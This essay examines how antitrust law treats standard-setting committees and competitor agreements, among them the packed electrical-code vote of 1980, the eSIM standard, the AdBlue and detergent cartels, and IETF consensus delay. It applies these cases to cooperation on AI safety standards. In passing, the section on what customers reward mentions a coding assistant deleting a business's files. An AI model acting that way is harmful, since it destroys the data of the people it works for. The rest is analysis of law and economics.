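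A $6 million test drives out the same newcomer whether or not it catches dangerous models, and whatever the motive for requiring it. Salop and Scheffman therefore treat harm to competitors and harm to consumers as separate conditions. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, propose asking whether the rivals' cost disadvantage is large enough to let the accused firm raise its price. Liebeler, a law professor, objected that they would count a practice's efficiency in the firm's favour only in extreme circumstances, and then only if it lowered prices directly. His objection has some force for safety tests, because the main benefit of a good test is preventing accidents, and that may never lower prices.

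A committee can reduce the damage without giving up the test, for instance by charging developers according to their sales. In the example, a fee of 60 cents per subscription would raise $6 million from the incumbent and $120,000 from the newcomer. The fees would pay for one shared testing laboratory, but not for a separate $6 million test at each company.

### The packed meeting of 1980

Makers of steel conduit used votes to exclude a competitor. The National Electrical Code is the main American code for electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership organisation, publishes the code and revises it every three years. In 1978 Carlon proposed that the code permit its plastic tubing, which carries wires through walls and floors. The tubing competed with metal conduit from Allied Tube & Conduit and other companies.

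A proposal first went to an expert panel, whose members could include manufacturers, electricians, builders and testing laboratories. The panel at first rejected Carlon's tubing but approved it in December 1979. The association's members then had to confirm the decision at their annual meeting. According to the 1986 *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied agreed with other steel companies to outvote Carlon's supporters by signing up new members just before the meeting. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people.

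Carlon lost by 394 votes to 390 at the association's meeting on 20 May 1980, according to the hearing transcript from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). The association had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. The steel companies together had 230 votes at the meeting. Of these, 155 came from Allied's recruits, who included executives, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Without those 155 votes, Carlon would have won by 390 to 239.

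The safeguard of balance failed because the meeting was open to anyone who joined in time, but nothing limited how many votes one company could bring. Carlon appealed to the association's Standards Council and its board, but both turned it down. It then asked for an interim amendment, which the directors refused partly because they still had doubts about safety. The association allowed the tubing in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

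Carlon sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The jurors found that Allied had subverted the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. But they did not find that Allied had broken the association's rules, and they thought Carlon had received a full and effective appeal.

Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that this made sense as antitrust law. He said at the hearing that if someone packed a meeting in Congress, people would call it legislative genius. He also noted that the jury had found that the steel companies really believed the tubing was unsafe. Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, replied that Allied had produced a different consensus from the one the process would otherwise have reached. He conceded that competitors may argue together against a product and even publish a joint pamphlet about its dangers. A justice asked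 whether Allied could have phoned existing members in the steel business and urged them to attend. Yerman thought that would probably not have been a subversion either.

Calling on existing members and paying for new ones differ little in effect, since either could have swung a vote this close. But existing members presumably have some interest in the association's work, and their number is limited, while a company with enough money can keep paying for new ones.

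### Noerr-Pennington and the right to lobby

Allied's main defence was that it had only been lobbying. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s, companies can jointly ask the government for a law that hurts their competitors without violating the Sherman Act. In the first case, from 1961, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public and legislators against truckers. The Court called the tactics reprehensible but held that the Act did not apply. It reasoned that Congress had meant the Act to regulate business activity, and that punishing political activity would raise problems under the First Amendment right to petition the government.

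Allied argued that influencing the electrical code amounted to influencing the law. Its lawyer said that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. The trial judge agreed, described the NFPA as "akin to a legislature" and threw out the jury's verdict. An appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by 7 to 2 on 13 June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. Under the rule, as LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* summarises it, a company with an economic interest has no immunity for conspiring to influence a private standards body, even one whose standards governments widely adopt, if the harm flows directly from the private action.

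The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had given the appeals court several reasons for this result. No government had authorised or supervised the NFPA's work on the code. Courts can presume that a government acts in the public interest, but a private party probably acts in its own interest. The agencies also cited a case in which AT&T required customers to use a special device with competitors' equipment and filed this rule with the federal regulator. The filing did not count as a petition because AT&T had decided on the rule in its own boardroom.

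The immunity still limited Carlon's claim. Its lawyer told the justices that it sought damages only for sales lost in the market itself, for instance in states that had not adopted the code, and not for sales lost because a government had made the code law.

By the same reasoning, the doctrine would protect AI developers who jointly asked Congress for a licensing law that would bankrupt their smaller competitors. They could not count on that protection if they wrote the same requirement into a private standard and hoped that Congress would copy it. A law can do more damage than a voluntary standard, but legislators can hear from the smaller companies and refuse to pass it, and voters can remove the legislators.

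### The eSIM standard and the 2019 letter

James and Hardin exploited a gap in ASME's procedures, and Allied exploited the NFPA's open membership. The GSM Association (GSMA), a trade association with more than 750 mobile operators as members, had procedures that already gave the operators control, so they did not need to exploit a weakness.

An eSIM is a chip built into a phone. The owner can download an operator's profile onto it instead of inserting a plastic SIM card, which makes it easier to change operators. Phones and networks need a common standard for this, which the GSMA wrote. *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (Delrahim, 2019) describes how the GSMA did so. Delrahim headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had investigated the process.

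A committee of operators first decided what the standard had to achieve. Phone makers and other companies then worked out the technical design while another committee of operators supervised. All participants voted on the result, and a simple majority was enough to approve it, but a further committee of operators made the final decision. One GSMA executive assured an American operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use."

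Three features of the resulting standard worried the department. Every compliant phone had to be able to lock itself to one operator's network. The owner had to approve each change of profile, so the phone could not switch by itself to a cheaper or stronger network. And only one profile could be active at a time, which ruled out using one operator for work calls and another for private ones. Delrahim accepted that there were technical obstacles to running several profiles at once, but thought a ban would discourage anyone from overcoming them.

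GSMA (2018) defended the lock as an option that American customers would have to consent to explicitly, for example when buying a phone subsidised by the operator. That is a legitimate use, since an operator that pays for part of a phone wants some assurance that the customer will stay. But only operators and their customers had the option, and a manufacturer could not sell a compliant phone without the locking feature.

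When North American operators lost a vote on a more durable lock, they started a separate process in their regional group, without phone makers or other outsiders, to make it mandatory there. Manufacturers could not easily ignore the standard, because operators sold the great majority of smartphones in the United States and controlled an American certification body that tested phones for compliance. Members of that body had to agree not to distribute phones it had not certified. The body dropped this boycott rule after the department objected.

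The GSMA proposed new procedures and asked for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Under them, any member can join the group that writes a standard, and operators cannot hold both the chair and deputy chair posts in any group. If the drafters cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs 71% of the vote. It then goes to a second group, where operators and non-operators must each approve it by a separate majority. Members who vote no must explain why. An independent panel hears appeals on any part of the process. Changing the procedures also requires both majorities.

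Requiring separate majorities would have weakened Allied's tactic, because 155 steel salesmen would have added votes only on the producers' side. But it would also have given each side a veto. A veto helps when the danger is a new restriction, such as a mandatory lock. When a code excludes any product it does not list, though, a veto can keep new products out, so the steel makers could have blocked plastic without recruiting anyone.

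The eSIM case is weaker evidence than the other two because no court tested the department's account. The department had closed an earlier investigation in October 2016, as MLex's *DOJ closes investigation of GSMA, mobile carriers over e-SIM standards* (2016) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter to the GSMA* says the second lasted nearly two years, and it ended without charges, according to Competition Policy International's *US DOJ Ends Wireless Carriers Probe With No Charges*. Delrahim called the old process "deeply flawed" and said only that the department had no present intention to challenge the new one, reserving the right to act if the GSMA used it anticompetitively. The GSMA therefore went too far when it claimed that the business review letter was "conclusive that the agency found no violation", in a statement quoted in *US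 Justice Dept Closes Antitrust Probe Over Wireless Carrier-Switching Technology*.

### Why courts let committees exclude products

Safety committees exist partly to exclude products, and the makers of those products lose sales as a result. A boiler code that approved every cutoff would be useless. Yerman told the justices that private standards bodies were "walking conspiracies" of competitors who decide whose products to accept. But he added that courts usually judge them under the rule of reason, because good standards and the information they spread help competition more than the exclusions harm it. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission took a similar view, saying that a company would generally not violate antitrust law by giving a committee accurate technical information about the dangers of a competitor's product.

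Keeping people with a stake in the outcome off committees would be a poor remedy, since they are often the ones who understand the product. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) describes their participation as ethical and valuable if the committee balances their interests and everyone discloses them and acts in good faith. ASME's members could have known who employed James, but he and Hardin hid their part in writing the question.

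Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented in the boiler case, thought the decision would discourage useful work. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to ruinous damages. He warned that ASME might stop answering, leaving people to learn about boiler safety from their own accidents or pay for a new bureaucracy. The majority pointed out that ASME had instead begun to publish its technical questions and answers, and that its review had found a few that needed correcting. This is a good reply for ASME, which had a budget of over $12 million a year, but a small standards body run by volunteers might well stop answering questions.

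The U.S. Supreme Court also left open how it would treat honest mistakes, noting that nobody had asked it to rule on a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by safety considerations.

Carlon's case is harder than Hydrolevel's on this point, because there was scientific evidence that the tubing could be dangerous in a fire. The three-storey limit suggests that the steel companies were partly right, and that the association might have reached a compromise in 1980 if it had decided on the evidence. Carlon would have had to accept a smaller market under such a compromise.

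### How AI safety standards compare

AI safety standards also depend on experts with a stake in the outcome. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and some will interpret rules that apply to a competitor. They will have more discretion than Hardin did. The boiler code referred to a visible water level, and an appeals court could tell from the text that his conclusion did not follow. If a committee decides that a developer's safeguards against weapons misuse are inadequate, a judge will find it much harder to tell whether the decision was honest.

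A safety rule can also favour one way of doing business. Some developers run their models on their own servers, while others publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, for anyone to download and run. A requirement to monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model is fairly cheap for the first kind of developer to meet and nearly impossible for the second. Rules like this prompt the complaint that safety advocates at large AI companies are "moat-digging". But the rule may have a sound safety reason, as the limits on plastic tubing may have had.

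AI safety standards lack some of what made the older standards powerful. None has anything like the legal force that 46 states gave the boiler code. Unlike phones and networks, safety testing doesn't need a single standard, so several testing organisations can work side by side, and a developer that distrusts one can go to another. Developers would lose this choice if the largest cloud providers or business customers all agreed to accept only one organisation's certificate, much as the American operators did with phones.

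Packing a meeting is also less of a danger in a group with only a few companies, though such a group may be unbalanced from the start. Delay is a greater danger for AI developers. Carlon waited four years to get its tubing into the code, but it could still sell the same product in 1984. An AI model can be out of date within months, so a developer that a committee wrongly excludes needs an appeal decided within weeks.

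## Carmakers and detergent makers that agreed under an environmental purpose

Competitors can also harm customers without excluding anyone, by agreeing to limit the quality of their own products. A driver who pays the same price for a dirtier car loses out much like one who pays more for the same car, but is less likely to notice. In four cases from the car and detergent industries, companies worked together on goals most people would welcome, such as cleaner exhaust or less packaging. Some agreed to do no more for the environment than they had to. Others did the environmental work but also used their contacts to coordinate what they charged or paid.

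### The American smog suit of 1969

According to TIME's *Autos*, the US government had encouraged carmakers to cooperate on pollution controls because exhaust fumes caused about 60% of the country's air pollution. In 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement to share their patents on these controls. On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had cooperated since 1953 to slow pollution control.

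Fifteen states made much the same claims in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date. One control, which cost car buyers $5 to $10, fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The states claimed that the industry could have fitted it to 1962 models nationwide, and that at least some carmakers were willing to, but that in 1961 they all agreed to wait another year outside California. In late 1962 and 1963, the carmakers allegedly agreed to delay an improved version, which California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

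Other alleged terms would have helped the carmakers sustain the delay. They evaluated outside inventors' patents together, and if one of them licensed such a patent, the others were entitled to equally good terms. An inventor with a better device therefore faced something close to a single buyer. The carmakers also agreed to limit publicity about their research.

Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since most of the benefit went to other people. A carmaker that fitted the device early would probably have gained few customers, but it would have shown regulators that every carmaker could fit one. TIME reported that executives had said it would be "technologically impossible" to put later exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the Justice Department, carmakers did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

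Nobody proved any of this at trial. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. Judge Curtis, who approved the settlement, wrote in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the government's theory was "novel and unadjudicated" and that knowledgeable people disagreed about who would have won.

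The carmakers paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Several states and cities had tried to block the settlement because a government victory at trial would have helped them claim triple damages. In 1976 a court dismissed the antitrust suits that 22 states and others had brought, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

The settlement, as revised in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to restrict one another's decisions about installation dates. They could send regulators a joint statement but could not agree not to send separate ones. They also had to license patents from the old pool without royalties. They could continue lawful joint research. The revised judgment expired after five years.

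### AdBlue tanks at BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen

The European Commission's case against German carmakers has better evidence because one of them confessed. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by adding AdBlue, a urea solution, to the exhaust. It can cut NOx emissions by 90%, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. The AdBlue comes from a separate tank that needs refilling.

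Agreeing on the tank can limit how well the car cleans its exhaust. Suppose a tank holds 16 litres and has to last 16,000 km. The car can then use at most a litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km, even if using more would remove more NOx. A carmaker that wanted cleaner exhaust would have to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often.

Between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the Commission found that they had decided not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. It treated the agreement as a restriction by object under Article 101.

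Daimler revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen was fined €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million, and all three companies acknowledged their part. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. It reduced all the fines by 20% for that reason, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

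The carmakers also did a good deal of lawful work in the same talks. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to them from the head of the European Commission's competition department, lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. One was a standard filler neck, which lets drivers use any AdBlue bottle or pump. Another was a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue, which each company configured for its own models. The companies could also prepare joint quality requirements for parts, because these were minimums and each company remained free to demand more.

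Similarly, the letter let the carmakers share the data needed to forecast AdBlue demand and plan enough places to refill, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. They could also prepare a common position on future emissions laws, as long as they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. AI developers who build a common testing tool could follow the same approach by letting each company choose how much testing to do beyond the common part.

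The case is strong evidence that the carmakers agreed to limit competition on emission cleaning, but weak evidence of how much extra NOx resulted. BMW Group replied that its AdBlue tanks and ranges were well above those agreed in the working groups, and that the Commission had explicitly recognised this. The company also used a second cleaning system that reduced its cars' need for AdBlue. The Commission dropped a separate charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*.

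### Fifteen years of silence about recycling

On 1 April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and ACEA, the trade association that organised their cartel, about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Mercedes-Benz also took part but avoided a €35 million fine because it had revealed the cartel, and all the companies admitted their involvement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*. The cartel lasted from May 2002 to September 2017. The UK's competition authority concluded a parallel case on the same day as the Commission's decision, with fines of over £77 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

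The carmakers agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing old cars, reasoning that dismantling was already profitable enough, and told each other confidential details of their contracts with dismantlers. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new one contained. Customers who don't know these figures cannot use them to choose a car, so carmakers have little reason to exceed the legal minimum.

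ACEA organised the meetings and contacts between the companies, according to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025). It was fined only €500,000, but like the engineers' society in the boiler case, it was liable for a scheme that protected other companies' sales. Carmakers had good reasons to discuss recycling through their association, since European law had recently given them duties concerning old cars, but they could fulfil those duties without agreeing on advertising.

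### Smaller packs at the same price

The detergent makers Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had a joint programme through their trade association to make washing powder less wasteful. Part of the programme was to make the powder more concentrated and sell it in smaller packs, which saves material and transport. The companies did not agree to do less for the environment, but if they had competed on price, customers would probably have received some of the savings.

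The companies agreed to keep prices the same when the packs shrank. *EU Fines P&G, Unilever Over Laundry Detergent Cartel* quotes Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, as saying that they also agreed on market shares. The ABA Journal's *EU Fines Procter & Gamble for Laundry Detergent 'Cartel'* reports the Commission's finding that they had tried to stop anyone from using the programme "to gain a competitive advantage". A company that reached supermarkets first with a cheaper small pack might have won customers from the other two.

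The European Commission had evidence that the detergent cartel ran from 7 January 2002 to 8 March 2005, according to its press release on Wired-Gov. Henkel revealed the cartel in 2008 and received full immunity. In April 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million, after a 10% reduction for settling. That December, France fined four detergent makers another €367.9 million in a related case, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011).

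The Commission said in the settlement, quoted by The Independent, that the environmental objective "did not require them to co-ordinate prices". Each company could have sold smaller packs and set its own price. A court could separate the lawful project from the unlawful deal fairly easily in this case, much as it could separate a shared safety test from a shared price for access to the tested models. The two were harder to separate in the AdBlue case, because the tank size was itself a technical choice that engineers might reasonably discuss.

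### When an agreement lowers safety and when it raises it

Holding back was profitable for the carmakers only because each could rely on the others to do the same. Being able to rely on rivals in this way can also improve safety, depending on what customers reward. Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn a profit of 10 if both meet only the legal minimum for safety. Making a safer product costs a firm 2, and if only one firm does it, it takes sales worth 5 from the other. Each cell of the table gives A's profit and then B's.

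| Customers reward safety | B makes a safer product | B stops at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a safer product** | 8, 8 | 13, 5 |
| **A stops at the minimum** | 5, 13 | 10, 10 |

Each firm earns more with the safer product, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leads both to make safer products, and each earns 8. The firms would prefer an agreement to provide only the minimum level of safety, which would earn them 10 each but leave their customers with less safe products.

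Now suppose customers notice who launches first but cannot tell who tested properly. Each firm earns 12, minus 2 if it tests. A firm that skips testing launches earlier and takes sales worth 5 from a rival that tests. Each untested product also causes accidents that cost both firms 3, for instance because buyers lose trust in the industry.

| Customers reward speed and cannot see safety | B tests | B skips testing |
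|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A skips testing** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Each firm now earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so when they compete, neither tests its product and each earns a profit of 6. An agreement to test would raise each firm's profit to 10 and prevent accidents that also hurt other people.

But the firms want this agreement only because accidents reduce their own earnings. If each untested product reduced each firm's earnings by 0.5 instead of 3, both would earn 11 by skipping the tests and 10 by testing. They would gain nothing from an agreement to test, even if the accidents killed thousands of people who had never bought the product. A voluntary agreement is therefore least likely when most of the damage falls on outsiders, which is also when safety most depends on something other than the firms' self-interest.

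Both kinds of agreement are also about equally easy to sustain. In a repeated game where the other firm discovers cheating after one period, the agreement to stop at the minimum lasts if the discount factor is at least (13 − 10)/(13 − 8), or 0.6. The agreement to test lasts if the factor is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or 0.5.

The carmakers' agreement to say nothing about recycling shows how companies can also change what customers reward. If no carmaker advertises recycled material, customers can't choose a car for it, as some might have. A published safety test instead gives customers information they can use to choose, and it doesn't require the firms to agree on when to launch.

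AI may resemble both cases, depending on the danger. A business notices when a coding assistant deletes its files and can switch to another supplier, and opponents of a slowdown argue that AI customers already punish unsafe products. But a customer who uses a model to write reports may never learn whether it would help someone else build a weapon, and may keep using it even after learning that it would. Publishing test results would help more with the first danger than with the second, for which developers may need binding requirements.

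### Joint research and joint targets

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) worked out when joint research leads to more research in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms make the same product. They first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. If firm 1 does research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂.

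The number β, between 0 and 1, is the spillover, meaning the share of one firm's progress that the other gets for free. Research costs each firm γx²/2, and the price is a − bQ when the firms together produce Q. If each firm chooses its research separately, each does

x = (2 − β)(a − A) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output, each does

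x = (1 + β)(a − A) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

Firms that decide together do more research than firms that decide separately when β is above one half. Firm 1's output is proportional to (a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂, so when β is below one half, firm 2's research hurts firm 1 by making firm 2 a stronger competitor. Firms that decide together take this harm into account and do less research. When β is above one half, each firm gains from the other's research, and firms that decide separately do too little because they ignore that benefit.

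For example, let a − A be 100, b be 1 and γ be 2. With a spillover of 0.2, each firm lowers costs by about 26 if it decides alone and by about 16 if they decide together. With a spillover of 0.8, each lowers costs by about 18 alone and about 31 together. If the firms with the 0.8 spillover also coordinate their output, their research lowers costs further, by about 38 each, but they produce 84 units in total instead of 104. Without cooperating, they would have produced about 88, so customers end up worse off despite the extra research.

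This supports the distinction that the American smog settlement drew between joint research and joint control of the market. It also suggests that the safety research best suited to cooperation is the kind with large spillovers, such as a method for making AI models refuse dangerous requests, which rivals can copy once they read about it. The result is less certain for safety than for costs, because a lower cost always raises a firm's profit in the model, while a safer product may not.

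Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel (2017) studied sustainability more directly in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* In their model, customers value sustainable products, and firms invest in sustainability before choosing their output or prices. If the firms coordinate their investments, they invest less and customers are worse off. This is because the firms avoid an expensive contest in which each improves its product to draw customers away from the other. The first payoff table shows the same effect.

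If the firms instead coordinate their output or prices, they invest more in sustainability, because they keep more of the extra money customers will pay for it. Customers may even gain, but only if the products are close enough substitutes and improving them is fairly cheap. Few authorities would allow price fixing on the strength of this result. But the agreements they are most inclined to allow, those limited to sustainability, reduce sustainability in the model.

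The result depends on customers being willing to pay for sustainability. If they aren't, as in the second payoff table, competition gives firms little reason to invest in it.

### The case for sustainability agreements

Supporters of sustainability agreements usually start from that second situation. They argue that a company suffers a first-mover disadvantage if it improves its product alone, because it pays more while its competitors keep selling the cheaper product to customers who want it. Much of the benefit also goes to people who aren't its customers. Governments could require the improvement by law, but this may take years, and companies can sometimes agree sooner.

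Their best example is probably an agreement among European makers of washing machines, which the Commission exempted under Article 101 in 1999. The manufacturers agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. This reduced choice and made the cheapest machines more expensive, but buyers recovered the extra cost through lower electricity bills. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. Unlike the German carmakers, these manufacturers could still compete to make better products.

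Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers had less success with a plan to replace ordinary chicken meat with meat from birds raised under somewhat better conditions. The Dutch competition authority objected in 2015, after a survey found that consumers would pay 82 cents more per kilo for an improvement that would cost them €1.46. In 2020 the authority reported that the chicken in supermarkets already met higher standards than the plan had required. Competition had apparently improved conditions more than the agreement would have, though nobody can know how quickly supermarkets would have acted if they had been allowed to agree.

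### The EU's horizontal guidelines of 2023

The Commission tried to distinguish helpful agreements from harmful ones in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under the guidelines, competitors restrict competition by object if they agree to limit technical development to the legal minimum for sustainability instead of cooperating on more ambitious goals. But a sustainability standard is unlikely to raise competition concerns if it meets six conditions.

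The process must be transparent and open to all interested competitors. Companies that don't want to take part must remain free to ignore the standard. Participants can accept binding requirements but must be free to exceed them. They may exchange only the sensitive information necessary for the standard. Outsiders must be able to adopt the standard later, on fair terms. The standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less.

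The AdBlue agreement would have failed the condition that participants remain free to go further, and the detergent makers' agreement on price would not have counted as part of a standard. Leading AI developers' combined market share would probably exceed the 20% limit, so they would have to show that a common safety standard had no significant effect on price or quality. They might be able to show this for a common test, but it would be harder for an agreement to delay.

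An agreement that misses one of these conditions can still be lawful. The companies can try to prove that it meets the four requirements of Article 101(3), one of which is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Under the guidelines, some benefits to society as a whole count, provided that the customers who pay for the agreement are among those who benefit and the benefits make up for their losses. For example, drivers who buy cleaner but more expensive fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

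By the same reasoning, AI customers could benefit from an agreement that prevented a disaster affecting everyone. The developers would first have to establish that preventing such a disaster counts as a sustainability objective. The guidelines give an open list of these objectives, which includes reducing pollution, upholding human rights and protecting animal welfare but doesn't mention AI safety. The developers would then have to show that the agreement was indispensable and that its benefits outweighed the delay. That would be much harder than it was for washing machines, because the Commission could calculate electricity savings from the machines' energy use, while the developers would have to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that had not yet happened.

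## Why consensus was slow at the Internet Engineering Task Force

To meet the European Commission's conditions, a standard must come from a process open to every interested competitor, which can take years. Any participant can object to a draft, and some will hold out for the version that suits their own products. The delay hurts customers and gives rivals a reason to keep meeting. The best measurements of this delay come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on, such as the rules for routing data.

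### Rough consensus

Anyone can send a proposal to one of the IETF's working groups, which debate it on email lists and at three meetings a year. A proposal moves forward when the group reaches "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the group's chair decides when this has happened, without a vote. To gauge opinion, a chair may ask each side to hum. The IETF has participants rather than members, so it would be unclear who was entitled to vote. The steel companies that packed the electrical code meeting in 1980 could not have bought votes at the IETF, but they could have paid people to attend and join the humming.

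A chair can declare rough consensus over an objection if the group has seriously considered it and concluded that the drawbacks of fixing the problem outweigh the benefits. The objector can appeal. Under an older IETF rule, 51% of a group is not enough for rough consensus, but Resnick thinks percentages are the wrong test. If a hundred people support a proposal and five raise a technical problem that nobody has answered, the group may not have consensus.

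Resnick also rejects horse-trading, in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals so that both go into the standard. Rejecting these trades keeps known flaws out, but it also removes one way for rivals to settle quickly.

### Simcoe's measurements

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) examined 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003 to find out how much of the delay came from commercial rivalry. The period suited the question because the internet was becoming a business, and company employees rose from about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

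Later standards may have been more complicated than early ones, so comparing only those two groups would prove little. Simcoe therefore used other IETF documents as a control group. Documents on the "standards track" specify exactly what a product must do to comply, while the others only describe an experiment or offer information. Both kinds pass through the same review, often in the same working group, but the second kind carries no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over it.

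Standards-track documents took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, while other documents took 595. Part of this gap may exist because standards need more care, so Simcoe examined whether it was wider in groups with more at stake commercially. He measured commercial stakes by the share of email domains on a group's list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". The gap widened by 7.8 days for each additional percentage point. Over the decade the share rose by about 30 points, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

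The estimate fell to 6.8 days when he compared only documents with similar characteristics, and to 5.4 when he compared documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3 when he corrected for the possibility that controversial standards had been moved to the other track to avoid a dispute. The effect was largest for protocols closest to applications, such as instant messaging, where Microsoft and AOL had sent rival proposals to the same group.

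This is good evidence that commercial stakes slowed the IETF, though it does not come from an experiment. A group that attracts many companies may also face technical problems that slow its standards but not its other documents. Simcoe did not try to establish whether faster standards would have been better for internet users. In earlier drafts of the article, he found that later documents cited slow standards more often. The wait may have improved those standards, or people may simply argue longer about important ones.

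### The waiting game

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains this kind of delay as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. In the simplest version of the model, two companies each propose a safety test. The company whose test becomes the standard gains more than its rival, but neither gains anything until they agree, so each would rather accept the other's test than have no standard. Neither can pay the other to concede. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because customers seldom take part in the negotiations and the payments might raise antitrust problems.

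If one company knew that its rival would give way tomorrow, it would wait. If it knew that the rival never would, it would concede now. In the symmetric equilibrium neither knows, and each concedes at random at a rate λ that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting a little longer. With an interest rate of r, waiting for a short time dt costs a company rb · dt, because it receives b later. It also brings a chance λ · dt that the rival concedes, which is worth an extra a − b. The two are equal when

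λ = rb / (a − b).

Since either company may be the first to concede, a concession comes at twice this rate, and the expected delay is

1 / (2λ) = (a − b) / (2rb).

Farrell and Simcoe's model is more general because each company knows only the quality of its own proposal. If both proposals have the same known quality, their condition for conceding reduces to this formula. Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed a waiting game with complete information in 1988.

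If r is 0.1 and the winner gets 6 while the loser gets 4, the expected delay is 2.5 years. If they get 5.5 and 4.5, it is about 1.1 years. The standard is worth 10 in total in both cases, but the delay is shorter in the second because the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is smaller.

The wait is also wasteful. A company can concede immediately and get b, and because it is indifferent between conceding and waiting, its expected payoff from waiting is also b. With payoffs of 6 and 4, each company can expect 4, while a coin toss on the first day would have given each an expected payoff of 5.

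Fast-moving industries also suffer this loss. If r doubles because products go out of date sooner, the expected delay halves, but the standard loses value twice as fast during the delay. AI companies might therefore settle in months what other industries settle in years and still lose the same share of the standard's value.

Meeting more often doesn't speed up consensus, because the companies are waiting for each other to concede. Farrell and Simcoe cite the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body that reported in 1994 that its efforts to speed up had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, but that preparing and developing standards still took about as long as before. Some groups never agree. A committee on ultra-wideband wireless technology disbanded after three years because its two factions could not compromise.

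### What a neutral drafter changes

If someone who sells neither product writes the first draft, neither company's proposal is the starting point. The companies will still argue about amendments, but an amendment usually matters less to them than the choice between two complete drafts. In the example, a neutral draft might change the payoffs from 6 and 4 to 5.5 and 4.5, which would cut the expected delay by more than half.

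It would also reduce the time competitors spend together. If the two companies met weekly until they agreed, they would meet about 130 times in the first case and 58 in the second. A drafter that consulted them separately could replace many of these meetings, as long as it did not pass one company's confidential plans to the other.

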